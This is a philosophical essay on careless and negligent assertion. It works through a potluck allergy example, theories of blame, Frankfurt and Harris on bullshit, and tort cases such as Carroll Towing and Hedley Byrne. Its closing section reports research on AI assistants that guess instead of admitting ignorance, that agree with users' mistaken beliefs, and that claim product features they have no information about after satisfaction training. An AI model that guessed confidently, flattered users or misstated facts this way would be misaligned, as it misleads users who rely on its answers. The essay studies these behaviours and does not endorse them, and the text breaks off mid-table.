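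George Sher and Randolph Clarke apply similar ideas to moral blame, and both reject step 1. In one of Clarke's examples, a house burns down because a man forgot to turn off the stove. We can suppose that he had never forgotten before, and that nothing had ever suggested he should be more vigilant. The sceptic then has nothing to trace the fault to, but many people would still blame him. For Clarke, the man is to blame if his awareness fell below a standard that we could reasonably expect him to meet, even if he isn't to blame for his ignorance.

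Murray and Vargas (2020), in *Vigilance and control*, give a more detailed account of the capacity. In their example, Randy promises Al that he'll buy some bourbon on the way to the office. He starts thinking about a paper he is writing, walks past the liquor store and arrives without the bourbon. Randy didn't decide to let Al down, and he may care about Al enough. Murray and Vargas argue that he failed to be vigilant. Human attention is limited, so people rely on cognitive control, which lets them work on one task while it monitors for signs that they should switch to another. Seeing the store should have reminded Randy of the errand. He is to blame because he could have met a reasonable demand on his attention and did not. Like Clarke, Murray and Vargas reject step 1, because they locate the fault in the lapse itself and not in an earlier decision.

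Unlike Randy, the woman at the potluck hadn't forgotten something she planned to do. But the question about peanut oil was a cue, much as the liquor store was. Most adults have heard of peanut allergies, so the question should have made her wonder why he was asking and whether she knew the answer.

Levy objects that we can't reasonably expect people to use capacities of this kind. Nobody can decide to notice something she hasn't noticed, so whether the thought comes to her is partly chance. Fernando Rudy-Hiller originally replied that we may expect someone to notice such things if she has noticed them before and nothing is stopping her now. He later conceded that she must also have some awareness of the risk that her attention will fail, and must know how to prevent it. This would excuse someone who had never been asked such a question before, but not someone who knows she tends to answer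 before thinking.

Philip Robichaud suggests a smaller change to the sceptic's argument, rejecting step 4. A driver may think it would be good to check his brake lights without thinking he is obliged to. If he doesn't check them and their failure causes an accident, Robichaud thinks he can be to blame for it. This view would cover the many speakers who ignore a faint sense that they should check, but not the woman in version 3, who has no such thought.

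Nomy Arpaly looks instead at whether someone's conduct shows that she cares too little about what matters morally. If it does, she can be to blame even if she isn't to blame for her ignorance, so Arpaly also rejects step 1. Arpaly rejects step 2 as well, because she thinks a state of mind such as a prejudiced belief can be blameworthy in itself. On this view, we would need to know why the woman didn't think. If she would have stopped to consider the same question from her boss, she had the attention to spare and didn't think the guest was worth it. If she would have given anyone the same quick answer, we learn less from her lapse about what she cares about. Matthew Talbert warns that people are too quick to see ill will in others, especially when harm has resulted, so the other guests will find it easy to believe that she didn't care after the ambulance has left.

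Joseph Raz's account is similar to the capacity accounts, but he doesn't treat negligence as a failure to use an idle capacity. In Raz (2010), in *Responsibility and the Negligence Standard*, and in a later book that Greenberg discusses, he holds that we are responsible for what we do both when our rational powers work and when they malfunction, as when a driver forgets to check his brakes and hits the car in front. Raz makes exceptions for people who are asleep or drugged, and for conduct outside a person's "domain of secure competence", meaning the things she can reliably do without great effort. So a driver with dementia might not be responsible for forgetting.

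Knowing what is in someone else's cooking is outside the woman's secure competence, but noticing that she doesn't know is well within it. Raz would therefore hold her responsible. His account may even be too narrow, since *Joseph Raz on responsibility and secure competence* (2024) argues that it misses some of what we are responsible for in his sense. But Raz distinguishes responsibility from liability to blame, and allows that a responsible person may have an excuse. He therefore denies step 1 only if it is about responsibility rather than blame. A sceptic could agree that the careless answer is the woman's own doing and still think that her ignorance excuses her from blame.

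Greenberg argues, against both Hart and Raz, that an unused or malfunctioning capacity doesn't necessarily reflect badly on anyone. He proposes combining the two approaches, so that someone is to blame for a lapse only if she had the capacity to avoid it and the lapse shows ill will or too little good will. This seems right to me. Imagine a host who has carefully answered forty questions about allergens in one evening and answers the forty-first without thinking. She could have done better, and her guest may be just as ill as in version 3, but it would be harsh to think worse of her for it. It would be fairer to think worse of someone who never considers what happens to people who believe her.

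It is less clear which step Seana Shiffrin would reject. In *The Moral Neglect of Negligence*, Shiffrin (2016) argues that culpable negligence is a serious wrong even apart from its consequences, and that philosophers and lawyers are mistaken to rank it so far below malice. A review on Jotwell groups her with Rosen and Holly Smith as "tracers", so she may well accept that the fault in a negligent act must come from something other than the act itself. But her account emphasises the agent's motives, which suggests an objection to step 4. A person can be lazy or self-absorbed for years without ever thinking it wrong, so if bad motives are enough for blame, we don't need to find a moment when that person knowingly did wrong.

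### Frankfurt and Harris on bullshit

Some careless speakers don't care whether what they say is true. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, credit Harry Frankfurt with recognising this indifference as distinct from lying. Frankfurt's fullest definition, according to Harris's *The Wrong of Bullshit*, is that a bullshitter is indifferent to whether her assertions are true and hides this indifference in order to manipulate people. Harris takes this definition from Frankfurt's later book *On Truth* and acknowledges that the earlier essays don't state all of it.

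On this definition, the woman in version 3 isn't a bullshitter, since she thinks she is telling the truth. Even the woman in version 2 may not be one. She doesn't care whether her answer is true, but she may only want to get the question over with, not to manipulate anyone.

Frankfurt considers bullshit always wrong. Harris offers three counterexamples:

- **The comforting parent.** A man who thinks that nobody can know whether there is an afterlife tells his grieving daughter about the one her dog has gone to.
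- **The undercover agent.** To infiltrate an enemy organisation, an intelligence agent has to pass as an expert in a field she knows nothing about, and makes things up as she goes along.
- **The habitual bullshitter.** Frankfurt says that constant bullshitting makes people unfit to keep track of how things are. Harris infers that a lifelong bullshitter eventually can't tell that he is indifferent to the truth, and so can't hide it. By Frankfurt's definition he is no longer bullshitting, which is like excusing a drunk driver because he has been drinking heavily for years.

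The examples of the parent and the agent show that bullshit can be justified, but they don't show that justified bullshit wrongs nobody. If the girl later learns that her father made the story up, she may feel that he owed her the truth, and he may apologise while thinking that he would do it again. In that case, making up the story would be a justified breach of a duty to her. The agent's case is easier, since people plotting against a country have little claim to honest answers from its spies.

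The habitual bullshitter doesn't show that people can be to blame for indifference that was never deliberate. A salesman who has invented product features for thirty years may no longer care what the products do, but he can still know that he is inventing them. If he can no longer tell, the sceptic can blame him for the years when he knew, just as we can blame a drunk driver for starting to drink. A better test would be someone who has always repeated, in good faith, whatever he hears. Harris also discusses such people and thinks they spread most bullshit.

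One of Frankfurt's own examples supports Harris better. Fania Pascal, who taught Wittgenstein Russian, had just had her tonsils out and told him she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein was disgusted. Frankfurt takes his complaint to be that she spoke mindlessly, without regard to whether she knew how such a dog feels. But someone who speaks mindlessly isn't hiding anything or manipulating anyone, so Frankfurt seems to recognise a kind of bullshit that his later definition excludes.

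Harris therefore counts unintentional indifference as bullshit, and holds that bullshit is wrong as such only when it is negligent. The parent and the agent are not at fault if a reasonable person would have done the same. Harris also thinks that people who have at least tacitly assured others that they care about the truth, as teachers do, have a special obligation to avoid bullshit. Briciu (2021), in *Bullshit, trust, and evidence*, proposes no longer defining bullshit by the speaker's indifference. Cardiff University's *Bullshit You Can Believe In* argues that people who sincerely repeat fake news are spreading bullshit, and describes Chris Heffer's idea of "epistemic negligence", in which a speaker has a duty to check a claim, doesn't check it and doesn't say so. Heffer thinks that ordinary readers have no such duty, but Harris invented the potluck example partly to show that someone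 with no special role can have one.

Negligence is a poor description of some deliberate bullshit. If a swindler improvises a medical history to win an old man's sympathy, it would be odd to complain that the swindler wasn't careful enough. Harris can reply that we blame the swindler for his scheme and not for bullshitting as such, but surely the old man would also complain that the swindler deceived him.

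Harris does not answer the sceptic either. He calls the roofing contractor in his example blameworthy for not looking, even if she is new to the work and profoundly ignorant. The sceptic would agree that she fell short of what a reasonable person would do, but would ask why she is to blame if she knew no better. Answering that question requires one of the replies about capacity or concern.

I would also keep the word "bullshit" for speakers who don't care whether they are right. The woman in version 3 does care, as her horror at the hospital shows, but she was inattentive. We can call her careless without deciding whether what she said was bullshit. The definition matters more for speakers that may have no intentions at all, such as chatbots.

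### What does intent add?

The guest's losses are the same in versions 1 and 3, so they don't explain why a lie seems worse than a careless mistake. Kotzee observes in *Bullshit Assertion* that anyone who asserts something false does the hearer a disservice by passing on bad information, whether she is lying or mistaken. This might suggest that a liar commits the same wrong as a careless speaker, only more seriously.

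But a liar may have checked the facts carefully. The woman in version 1 might have read the label twice before deciding what to say, so her fault can't be an extreme form of not checking. The guest trusts her to tell him what is in the dish, and she uses that trust to make him believe something else.

Suppose he says, "Thanks, I'll just make sure with the cook." The liar has to talk him out of it or give up her plan. The woman in version 3 has no reason to object and might even be relieved. Like him, she wants him to have the right answer, though she is careless about giving it. The liar can get what she wants only if he doesn't have it. This seems to me a difference in kind. The liar also fails to protect him from a mistake, so she may wrong him in both ways.

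The reckless speaker in version 2 resembles the liar because she knows she is guessing but lets the guest think she knows the answer. She doesn't need him to believe anything false about the food. On Frankfurt's account, liars deceive people about the facts or about their own beliefs, while bullshitters deceive people about what they themselves are doing. The guest is satisfied with her "no" only because he mistakes a guess for knowledge. If she realises this, she is using his trust, as a liar does.

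Lying is not always worse than speaking carelessly. Most people would rather hear a lie about how much you love their casserole than a careless answer about an allergen. Shiffrin is right to object to a fixed ranking. Frankfurt considers bullshitters worse than liars because a liar at least pays attention to the truth, but his reasons concern the speaker's habits and the value of truth to a civilised society. They don't show that a lie about an allergen wrongs the guest less than a careless answer would.

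Intent also affects how the guest should treat her afterwards. If she was careless, he may ignore her opinions about food but still believe her when she says she is sorry. If she lied, he has reason to doubt the apology too.

### What a blameless speaker owes

If the sceptic is right, the woman in version 3 probably isn't to blame for her answer. But she may still have wronged the guest, and Rosen himself insists that this is a separate question. His example is Smith, an ordinary American father in about 1952, who saves for his sons' education but not for his daughters'. Rosen thinks that Smith treats his daughters unfairly and violates a duty, but isn't to blame, because it would have taken exceptional moral insight to see through what everyone around him believed. When his daughters eventually reproach him, Rosen says, it would be unseemly for him to do anything but apologise, ask their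 forgiveness and make amends if he can.

Rosen compares this with a careful driver who injures a pedestrian through no fault of his own. The driver may rightly feel terrible, both because someone was hurt and because he was the one who did it. Bernard Williams called this feeling agent-regret. Rosen adds that in one sense the driver, unlike Smith, did nothing wrong.

Suppose the woman owed the guest care. In version 4, where she relied on a misprinted label, she is like the driver. She can say how sorry she is that it happened, and it would be strange if she left someone else to take him to hospital, but she has no breach to admit. In version 3 she is more like Smith. "I'm sorry, I should have checked" is the right thing to say even if the sceptic has convinced her that she isn't to blame, because it acknowledges that she didn't give the guest the care he was entitled to. If her carelessness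 cost him money, she may have a reason to offer to pay, much as the blameless captain in Gardner's example owed for the damaged pier.

Some philosophers would say that without blame there was no wrong to apologise for. Jotwell's review of Nicolas Cornell describes a case in which the law treated someone as negligent for failing to see something, although on Cornell's reading the person had looked where he was going. Sceptics about negligence reply that a duty can't be moral if it binds people even when they have no real opportunity to comply. But the woman did have an opportunity in one sense, since nothing prevented her from saying "I don't know". It just didn't occur to her. Anyone who thinks this deprived her of the opportunity must say the same about the man who left the stove on.

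Rosen also claims that the victim of a blameless wrong is morally obliged to forgive it. That is too strong, or at least needs qualifying. Perhaps the guest should give up his resentment if he learns that she couldn't have been expected to do better. But he doesn't have to trust her next time, and he may reasonably wait for the apology before he lets the matter drop.

Her duty to correct the answer is harder to dispute. Suppose ten minutes later she notices the bottle of peanut oil while the guest is still eating. Whatever excused her answer no longer applies, because she now knows he is relying on something false. If she thinks she ought to speak up but says nothing to avoid embarrassment, she knowingly does wrong, which is what the sceptic requires for blame. The same is true in version 4, where her original answer was faultless. In version 5 the guest is in no danger, so she owes him much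 less, but she should probably still admit that she hadn't checked, since he may be planning to ask her about the dessert.

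## How careful must a speaker be, and how much must the hearer check?

The woman at the potluck should have taken more care over her answer, but she didn't have to be certain. How much she should check or hedge depends partly on the harm a mistake could do. If the guest asks about coriander because he dislikes the taste, a guess will do. If he mentions that peanuts have put him in hospital twice, she should ask the cook or admit that she doesn't know. It also depends on how hard the cook is to find and whether the guest could just as easily look at the bottle himself. She owes more care to a six-year-old who can't read the label than to a chemist.

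A speaker's apparent expertise matters too, even if she has none. Suppose she spilled wine on her dress and has borrowed the caterer's apron. A guest will assume that she knows what is in the food. Once she realises that she looks like the caterer, she must either correct that impression or answer with the care expected of a caterer.

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood* (2021), the philosopher Jennifer Saul gives an example of how a speaker's role can affect whether a false statement is negligent. Fred, a public health official, remembers hearing that COVID-19 rates are going down. He announces this at a press conference without checking, and it is false. Saul calls this a negligent falsehood, but she adds that it may not be negligent for Bob the bartender to say the same thing to a friend. People assume that Fred has seen the figures, he could easily look them up, and far more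 people will act on what he says.

### The Hand formula

A well-known formula for weighing such considerations comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), in which a federal appeals court in New York had to decide who should pay for a sunken barge. In January 1944, two men from a tug badly adjusted the lines holding six barges to a pier in New York harbour, and the barges broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the bargee, the man who looked after the barge, had gone ashore the previous afternoon.

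The barge's owner wanted full compensation, so the court had to decide whether the owner had been careless too. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*) and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). An owner who leaves out a precaution is liable if

*B* < *P* × *L*

To apply this to the potluck, suppose that one dish in ten contains peanut oil and that one in twenty people who ask about it are allergic. A careless "no" then has a 1-in-200 chance of making someone ill. If the illness costs 10,000 dollars, the expected loss is 50 dollars. Asking the cook takes a dollar's worth of the woman's time, so she should ask. The table shows how the result changes with the situation. All the figures are invented.

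| Situation | Chance of harm to each hearer | Expected loss | Is a 1-dollar check due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guest asks without saying why | 1 in 200 | 50 dollars | Yes |
| He says that he is allergic | 1 in 10 | 1,000 dollars | Yes |
| He asks about something that is almost never dangerous | 1 in a million | 1 cent | No |
| A speaker makes an equally safe claim to a million people | 1 in a million | 10,000 dollars in total | Yes |

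Strictly, *P* should be how much the precaution reduces the risk. If asking the cook would catch only half of the mistakes, it would save 25 dollars on average, not 50.

Hand applied the formula without figures. He considered the short January days and the wartime traffic, in which people were constantly moving barges in a hurry. He concluded that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during working hours, though he also said that a bargee must be able to go ashore at times.

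One objection is that the formula measures efficiency rather than what one person may demand of another. It adds up costs and benefits without regard to who gets them. Suppose the woman is hosting the party and knows that a confident, funny "no" will amuse a hundred guests more than "I'm not sure" would. If each laugh is worth 60 cents, the joke is worth 60 dollars, more than the expected loss of 50 dollars. Under the formula, she may make the joke, but the man who asked about peanut oil can reasonably object to having his health risked for everyone else's entertainment.

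Scanlon's test, which asks whether someone could reasonably reject a principle, avoids this result if we compare people one at a time. If the host admits she isn't sure, nobody loses more than 60 cents, but if she doesn't, the guest runs a risk worth 50 dollars. This comparison works less well for large audiences. If Fred doesn't spend a dollar on checking before he addresses a million people, each of them runs a risk worth only a cent. No single listener seems to have much of a complaint, although on average one of them will lose 10,000 dollars. Perhaps Fred owes it to them to check because he accepted a job that involves checking.

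The formula also doesn't explain why the duty is owed to the guest. A town could get people to take an efficient amount of care by fining careless speakers and giving none of the money to the hearers. The formula is therefore more useful as a rough guide to how much care a speaker owes than as an explanation of why hearers have a right to it.

### "I think so, but read the label"

Hedging usually takes less effort than checking. Suppose the guest asks whether the dish is free of peanut oil, and the woman says, "I think so, but read the label." She has told him that she could be wrong and how he can find out. This warning takes her about two seconds, so on Hand's formula she should nearly always give one if she isn't going to check.

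A guest who ignores his host's hedge can hardly complain that she misled him, but hedging doesn't free her from every duty. She must believe what she says and have some reason to, because he will probably give her opinion a little weight. There must also be a label that he can find and read.

A speaker can also hedge too much. If she has seen the cook pour in peanut oil, "you might want to read the label" is too weak a warning. If she adds "but I could be wrong" to everything she says, even her own address, the hedge isn't useful, because hearers can't tell her guesses from what she knows.

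A professional may have to do more than admit what she hasn't checked. The Oxford Uehiro Centre discusses a doctor who tells a patient that a therapy works without knowing whether it does. She misrepresents how much she knows, which the Centre describes as a failure of "epistemic diligence". She isn't lying or indifferent to the truth, since she would tell the patient the truth if she knew it. She could correct the misrepresentation by saying, "I haven't looked at the evidence." That would be enough at a party, but a patient goes to a doctor partly so that someone will look at the evidence.

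### People who repeat false news

In *Poisonous Words* (Cardiff University, 2018), Chris Heffer argues that speakers can be epistemically negligent only if they have a duty of epistemic care, and that the stronger this duty is, the more they must check and hedge their claims. His example is a tweet Donald Trump sent as a presidential candidate, which said that large-scale voter fraud was taking place. Heffer argues that a candidate has a strong duty of care towards voters, that a minimal investigation would have shown the claim to be very unlikely, and that Trump presented it as obvious.

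Heffer's general principle in *All bullshit and lies* (2020) is that untruthfulness becomes unethical when it unjustifiably breaches the trust a hearer has placed in the speaker. Sincerity does not excuse the speaker on this account. Heffer imagines a "Credulous Trump" who hears only unreliable news and believes everything he repeats. This president can be negligent even though he is neither lying nor bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense.

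Heffer is much more lenient towards ordinary readers who pass on false news, whom he considers at most epistemically irresponsible. In *The Wrong of Bullshit*, Harris answers with the potluck example, where the speaker has no special role, and adds two objections. First, Heffer treats epistemic irresponsibility as an intellectual vice rather than a moral one, but people can be morally to blame for intellectual vices. Second, Heffer considers only readers who repeat a story from a generally reliable source, so his argument doesn't excuse people who repeat stories from unreliable sources.

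The potluck case is only weak evidence about people who share news. The guest asked a question and was about to act on the answer, whereas someone who reposts an article usually hasn't been asked anything. Heffer could reply that the woman acquired a specific duty by answering, but then many ordinary people have such duties, including anyone who sends a health story to a worried friend.

Harris and Heffer need not disagree about reliable sources. A reply to Heffer on the Cardiff University blog describes a hypothetical case in which a reputable news outlet publishes a false story because of one journalist's uncharacteristic lapse. Like the woman who trusted a misprinted label, readers who believe the story and repeat it are not negligent, since they are right to trust the outlet.

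Saul's view falls between the two. She discusses the false claim that masks reduce a wearer's oxygen by up to 60%. A politician, journalist or medical professional who repeats it commits a negligent falsehood, because such people should know better or know to check. An ordinary member of the public may not be negligent, because not everyone is in a position to know better. Experts also have a responsibility to correct the claim in a way that has a lasting effect.

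Harris prefers Saul's account to Heffer's because it includes the likely consequences and the speaker's ability to avoid harm, as well as her role. Applied consistently, though, these considerations may justify judging ordinary people more harshly than Saul does. Suppose someone shares the claim about masks with 300 friends, each of whom has a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10,000 dollars as a result. The expected loss is 3 dollars. Her evening is worth more than that, so she needn't spend it reading medical studies. But she could instead keep the claim to herself, or ask whether anyone knows if it is true. So her inability to check doesn't excuse her for presenting the claim as fact, even though it excuses her for not checking. Still, presenting it as fact is a small fault if the expected loss is only 3 dollars.

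### True statements that mislead

Speakers can also carelessly convey something false through a collection of true statements, which is the focus of Saul's earlier chapter, *Negligent Falsehood, White Ignorance, and False News*. For example, each news report of a crime committed by a Black man may be accurate, but if broadcasters air such stories disproportionately often, viewers get a false and very damaging impression of who commits crimes. The carelessness is in how the stories are selected, even if reporters checked each one. If many stations each contribute a few stories, it may be hard to find anyone responsible for the overall impression.

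In her later lecture, Saul reserves "negligent falsehood" for careless claims that are false, and calls the careless use of truths "negligent misleading". Fred, the health official, misleads negligently if he truthfully says that confirmed cases are falling but doesn't consider the shortage of tests. He has excellent grounds for what he says, but he hasn't thought about what people will conclude from it. Similarly, if the woman at the potluck forgets about the oil and truthfully tells an allergic guest that she put no peanuts in the dish, the truth of her words would be a poor defence.

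A speaker can foresee only so much. In 2006 the political scientist Walter Mebane wrote that a test for election fraud based on Benford's law, which describes how often different digits occur in certain sets of numbers, was worth taking seriously. After the 2020 American election, people misapplied the law to the first digits of local vote totals and claimed that Joe Biden had stolen the election. Saul doesn't think Mebane's original statement was misleading in its context. But Mebane quickly wrote another paper explaining that those digits can't show whether there was fraud, and Saul thinks it is sometimes important for experts to intervene in this way. Mebane was in a similar position to the woman who relied on a misprinted label and then notices the mistake while the guest is still eating.

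### Tramways and credit references

English courts were slow to hold people liable for careless statements that they honestly believed. *Derry v Peek*, which the House of Lords decided in 1889, concerned a tramway company in Plymouth. An Act of Parliament allowed the company to use steam power if the Board of Trade consented. The directors issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam, without mentioning the condition. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for most of the tramways, the company failed, and Peek sued the directors for deceit.

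He lost. Lord Herschell held that deceit requires fraud, and that a false statement is fraudulent only if the speaker knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. Someone who doesn't care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it, but someone who is merely careless may fully believe a false statement. This is the difference between versions 2 and 3 of the potluck. Herschell added that a person who deliberately ignores the facts has no honest belief and is as fraudulent as a liar. Clifford's shipowner came close to doing this.

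A judge in the court below had written that hearers have a right to be told only true things. Herschell thought this was too broad, because it would make people liable for entirely innocent mistakes. But he saw good reasons to make carelessness over a prospectus a legal wrong, and thought Parliament would have to do it. According to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek*, Parliament passed the Directors Liability Act in 1890 in response, and Herschell's test for fraud is still good law. Peek might have lost even under a rule against carelessness, because Herschell thought a reasonable man in the directors' position could well have believed what they did. A general reporting to the Board of Trade had made the same mistake.

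*Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964) went further. Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, wanted to know whether its client Easipower could pay its bills. According to Sapienza University of Rome's *Hedley Byrne Heller*, Easipower's bank replied free of charge that the company was "considered good for its ordinary business engagements", in a letter headed "without responsibility on the part of this bank". Easipower went into liquidation, and the agency lost £17,000.

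The agency lost in court because of the disclaimer. This was hardly unfair, since the bank had received the request on the understanding that it would take no responsibility, according to *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller*. But the House of Lords said that a speaker can owe a duty of care even without a contract. Lord Devlin, in a passage quoted in *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference*, described this as a responsibility "voluntarily accepted or undertaken", either through a general relationship, such as that between solicitor and client, or for a particular transaction. Lord Reid thought that a reasonable person who knows that someone is relying on his skill has three options. He can decline to answer, answer with a clear warning that he accepts no responsibility, or simply answer, in which case he accepts some responsibility for answering carefully.

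This is close to the assurance theory, which says that the woman became responsible to the guest by telling him something. But Lord Reid also said that careful people often give definite opinions on social occasions without the care they would take in business. By that reasoning, the guest might have trouble showing that the woman owed him such care at a potluck.

English law later moved away from the idea that a speaker decides how much responsibility to accept. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), a woman bought a house after a surveyor working for her mortgage lender reported that it needed no essential repairs. He had failed to check whether a chimney still had proper support, and it later fell through the roof. The surveyor's firm had disclaimed responsibility, but the House of Lords held it liable because a statute allowed only reasonable disclaimers. The buyer had paid for the valuation,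 and people buying modest houses seldom commission another, so a disclaimer does less to shift the responsibility for checking onto them.

In the United States, courts often follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's summary of the law of civil wrongs. It makes a speaker liable for careless false information if all of these conditions hold:

- She supplies it in the course of her business, profession or employment, or in a transaction in which she has a financial interest.
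- She supplies it to guide other people in their business transactions.
- She fails to take reasonable care in obtaining or communicating it.
- The hearer loses money because he justifiably relies on it.

A careless speaker is usually liable only to a limited group of people whom she means to guide, or whom she knows the recipient means to guide, and only for the kind of transaction she has in mind. An accountant who prepares a report for one bank isn't normally liable to everyone who reads it. A disclaimer can also defeat a claim by making it unreasonable to rely on the information.

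The guest at the potluck would need a different rule, since his harm is physical rather than financial. Section 311 covers physical harm caused by careless false information. It also covers harm to other people whom the speaker should expect to be in danger, so it might help the guest's allergic sister if he passes the answer on to her.

None of these rules compensates anyone merely for having a false belief. Someone who read the tramway prospectus and believed it but bought no shares would have been as mistaken as Peek but would have had no claim. In *Derry v Peek*, Lord Halsbury repeated the old rule that fraud without damage gives no right to sue. He also had considerable doubts about whether Peek had bought his shares because of the statement about steam. The guest in version 5 has nothing to sue for either, but the moral question is separate. Herschell thought that directors had a moral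 duty of care over a prospectus before any statute made it a legal one.

### Careless hearers

The guest knew about his allergy when he took the woman's word for what was in his dinner. On Hand's formula, he was careless too. Suppose that flat answers like hers are right 95% of the time. He still has a one-in-twenty chance of a reaction that costs 10,000 dollars, which is an expected loss of 500 dollars. Asking the cook would cost him about a dollar.

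Courts have treated careless hearers differently. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor selling a share in his practice told the buyer that it brought in about £300 a year. The buyer could have examined the papers, which showed only about £200, but he didn't. The Court of Appeal still let him out of the contract. By contrast, section 552A of the *Restatement* denies any compensation to a hearer who was negligent in relying on a careless statement. Many American states now reduce compensation in proportion to fault, although courts disagree about how this fits with the requirement that reliance be justifiable.

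In *Carroll Towing*, the Second Circuit reduced the compensation for the owner of the barge *Anna C* but didn't cancel it. The owner recovered everything for the propeller damage, because a bargee couldn't have prevented it. But a bargee could have called for help before the barge sank, so the owner had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

The same division makes sense at the potluck. Suppose the guest's mouth starts to tingle after the first bite, but he finishes the plate because the woman said the dish had no peanut oil. She is responsible for the first bite, and he shares responsibility for the rest.

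It is less obvious that the guest shares responsibility for the first bite. Hand reasoned that an unattended barge endangers other vessels, and that an owner who would be liable for damage to them must accept less for damage to his own barge. But the guest endangers only himself, and he doesn't owe it to the woman to doubt her. One reason people ask questions is to avoid finding out for themselves, so there would be little point in asking if he had to check every answer.

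Harris expects more of hearers. He recommends an early Buddhist view on which another person's word is never enough for knowledge. A hearer may accept a claim provisionally, but he should claim to know it only after confirming it by his own experience. The obvious way for the guest at the potluck to confirm the answer would be to eat the dish, but Harris sensibly allows that some claims would be foolish to test. His advice is more useful if the guest's sister asks him about the food. He can tell her "someone said there's no peanut oil in it" instead of stating it as fact, and she can decide whether to ask the cook.

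A hearer bears more of the responsibility if he knows much more than the speaker about what is at stake, if he can check easily, or if he ignores a sign that something is wrong. A guest who asks casually and doesn't mention his allergy has withheld the fact that would have made most people careful. Credulity alone is a weaker reason to blame a hearer, especially if the speaker knows about it. If the woman knows that her elderly neighbour believes whatever people tell him, she should be more careful with him than with anyone else at the table.

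If the guest shares the responsibility, he may be able to ask her for less money, but her answer was no less careless. He may reasonably accept two thirds of his hospital bill, but it would be odd for her to apologise for two thirds of what she said. He still has a complaint unless she did enough in the first place, for instance by telling him to read a label right in front of him.

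## How do AI assistants mislead without intent, and what does it do to users?

Suppose the guest is in a restaurant the following week and asks a chatbot whether the curry there contains peanut oil. The chatbot answers fluently within seconds, but its wording doesn't show how good the grounds for the answer are. If the answer is false, probably nobody at the company that made the chatbot meant to mislead him. Errors like this arise largely from how companies build AI assistants.

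Developers build AI assistants in two stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. In post-training, the developer turns the model into an assistant. Typically, people rate or compare its answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the ones they preferred. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

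### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

A language model would make some false statements even if its training text contained no errors. A model assigns a probability to every possible statement, so one could use it to sort true statements from false ones by accepting only those above a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at this sorting task. The proof assumes that possible falsehoods far outnumber truths and that the model's probabilities roughly match how often things occur in the text. A model can learn to sort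 correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, and each person has 364 wrong ones. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It rarely gets a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the text.

A finished assistant could still avoid these errors by admitting ignorance. It often doesn't, and Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

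Suppose a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, answering earns *p* points on average. That is better than nothing however small *p* is, so even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday pays. If a wrong answer costs 3 points, the average becomes

*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3

which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.75. In general, with a penalty of *L* points, answering pays only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*). (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but its own formula gives 3.)

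To see how this affects a ranking, suppose two models are each certain of 60 answers out of 100 and have a one-in-five chance of getting each of the others right. One answers only the 60, while the other answers everything and on average gets 68 right and 32 wrong.

| Penalty for an error | Confidence needed | Score of the cautious model | Score of the guessing model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60 | 68 |
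| 1 | 50% | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 75% | 60 | −28 |
| 9 | 90% | 60 | −220 |

Most tests use the scoring in the top row, which favors the guessing model. Ideally the penalty for a wrong answer would reflect the harm it does, much as in Hand's formula. Kalai and colleagues think this is impractical, because the harm depends on the question and who is asking. They propose stating a penalty in the instructions instead, so that a model can adjust to it.

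For the peer-reviewed version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They told each model how much credit it would get for abstaining, which is equivalent to setting a penalty for errors. When the equivalent penalty was 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero, so each would have done better to answer "I don't know" every time. A negative score at 3 points means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, even though its instructions made abstaining the better choice below 75% confidence.

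They also tried a simple remedy, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers conflict. Under ordinary scoring, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who wants a high accuracy score has a reason to leave it out. When the instructions stated the scoring rule, the same remedy raised every model's score.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it shows only what an ideal test-taker would do, not how far these tests have shaped any particular assistant. Most of the authors did the work at OpenAI, which makes GPT-5. The questions ask for obscure facts, so an assistant should do better on everyday ones.

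### Why agreement pays

Ratings can distort answers too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) reported that assistants changed their answers when users disagreed with them. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite this work for the explanation that training on ratings teaches models to agree with users, because agreement earns higher ratings. They also cite a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, in which seven families of models agreed with users' mistaken beliefs 63.7% of the time on average when users added a remark such as "I believe the answer is X".

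*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. In its simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, and the assistant has information about the cheapest product. The table shows how often the small model Llama 3 8B claimed that the cheapest product had the feature.

| The assistant's information | Before training | After training |
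|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
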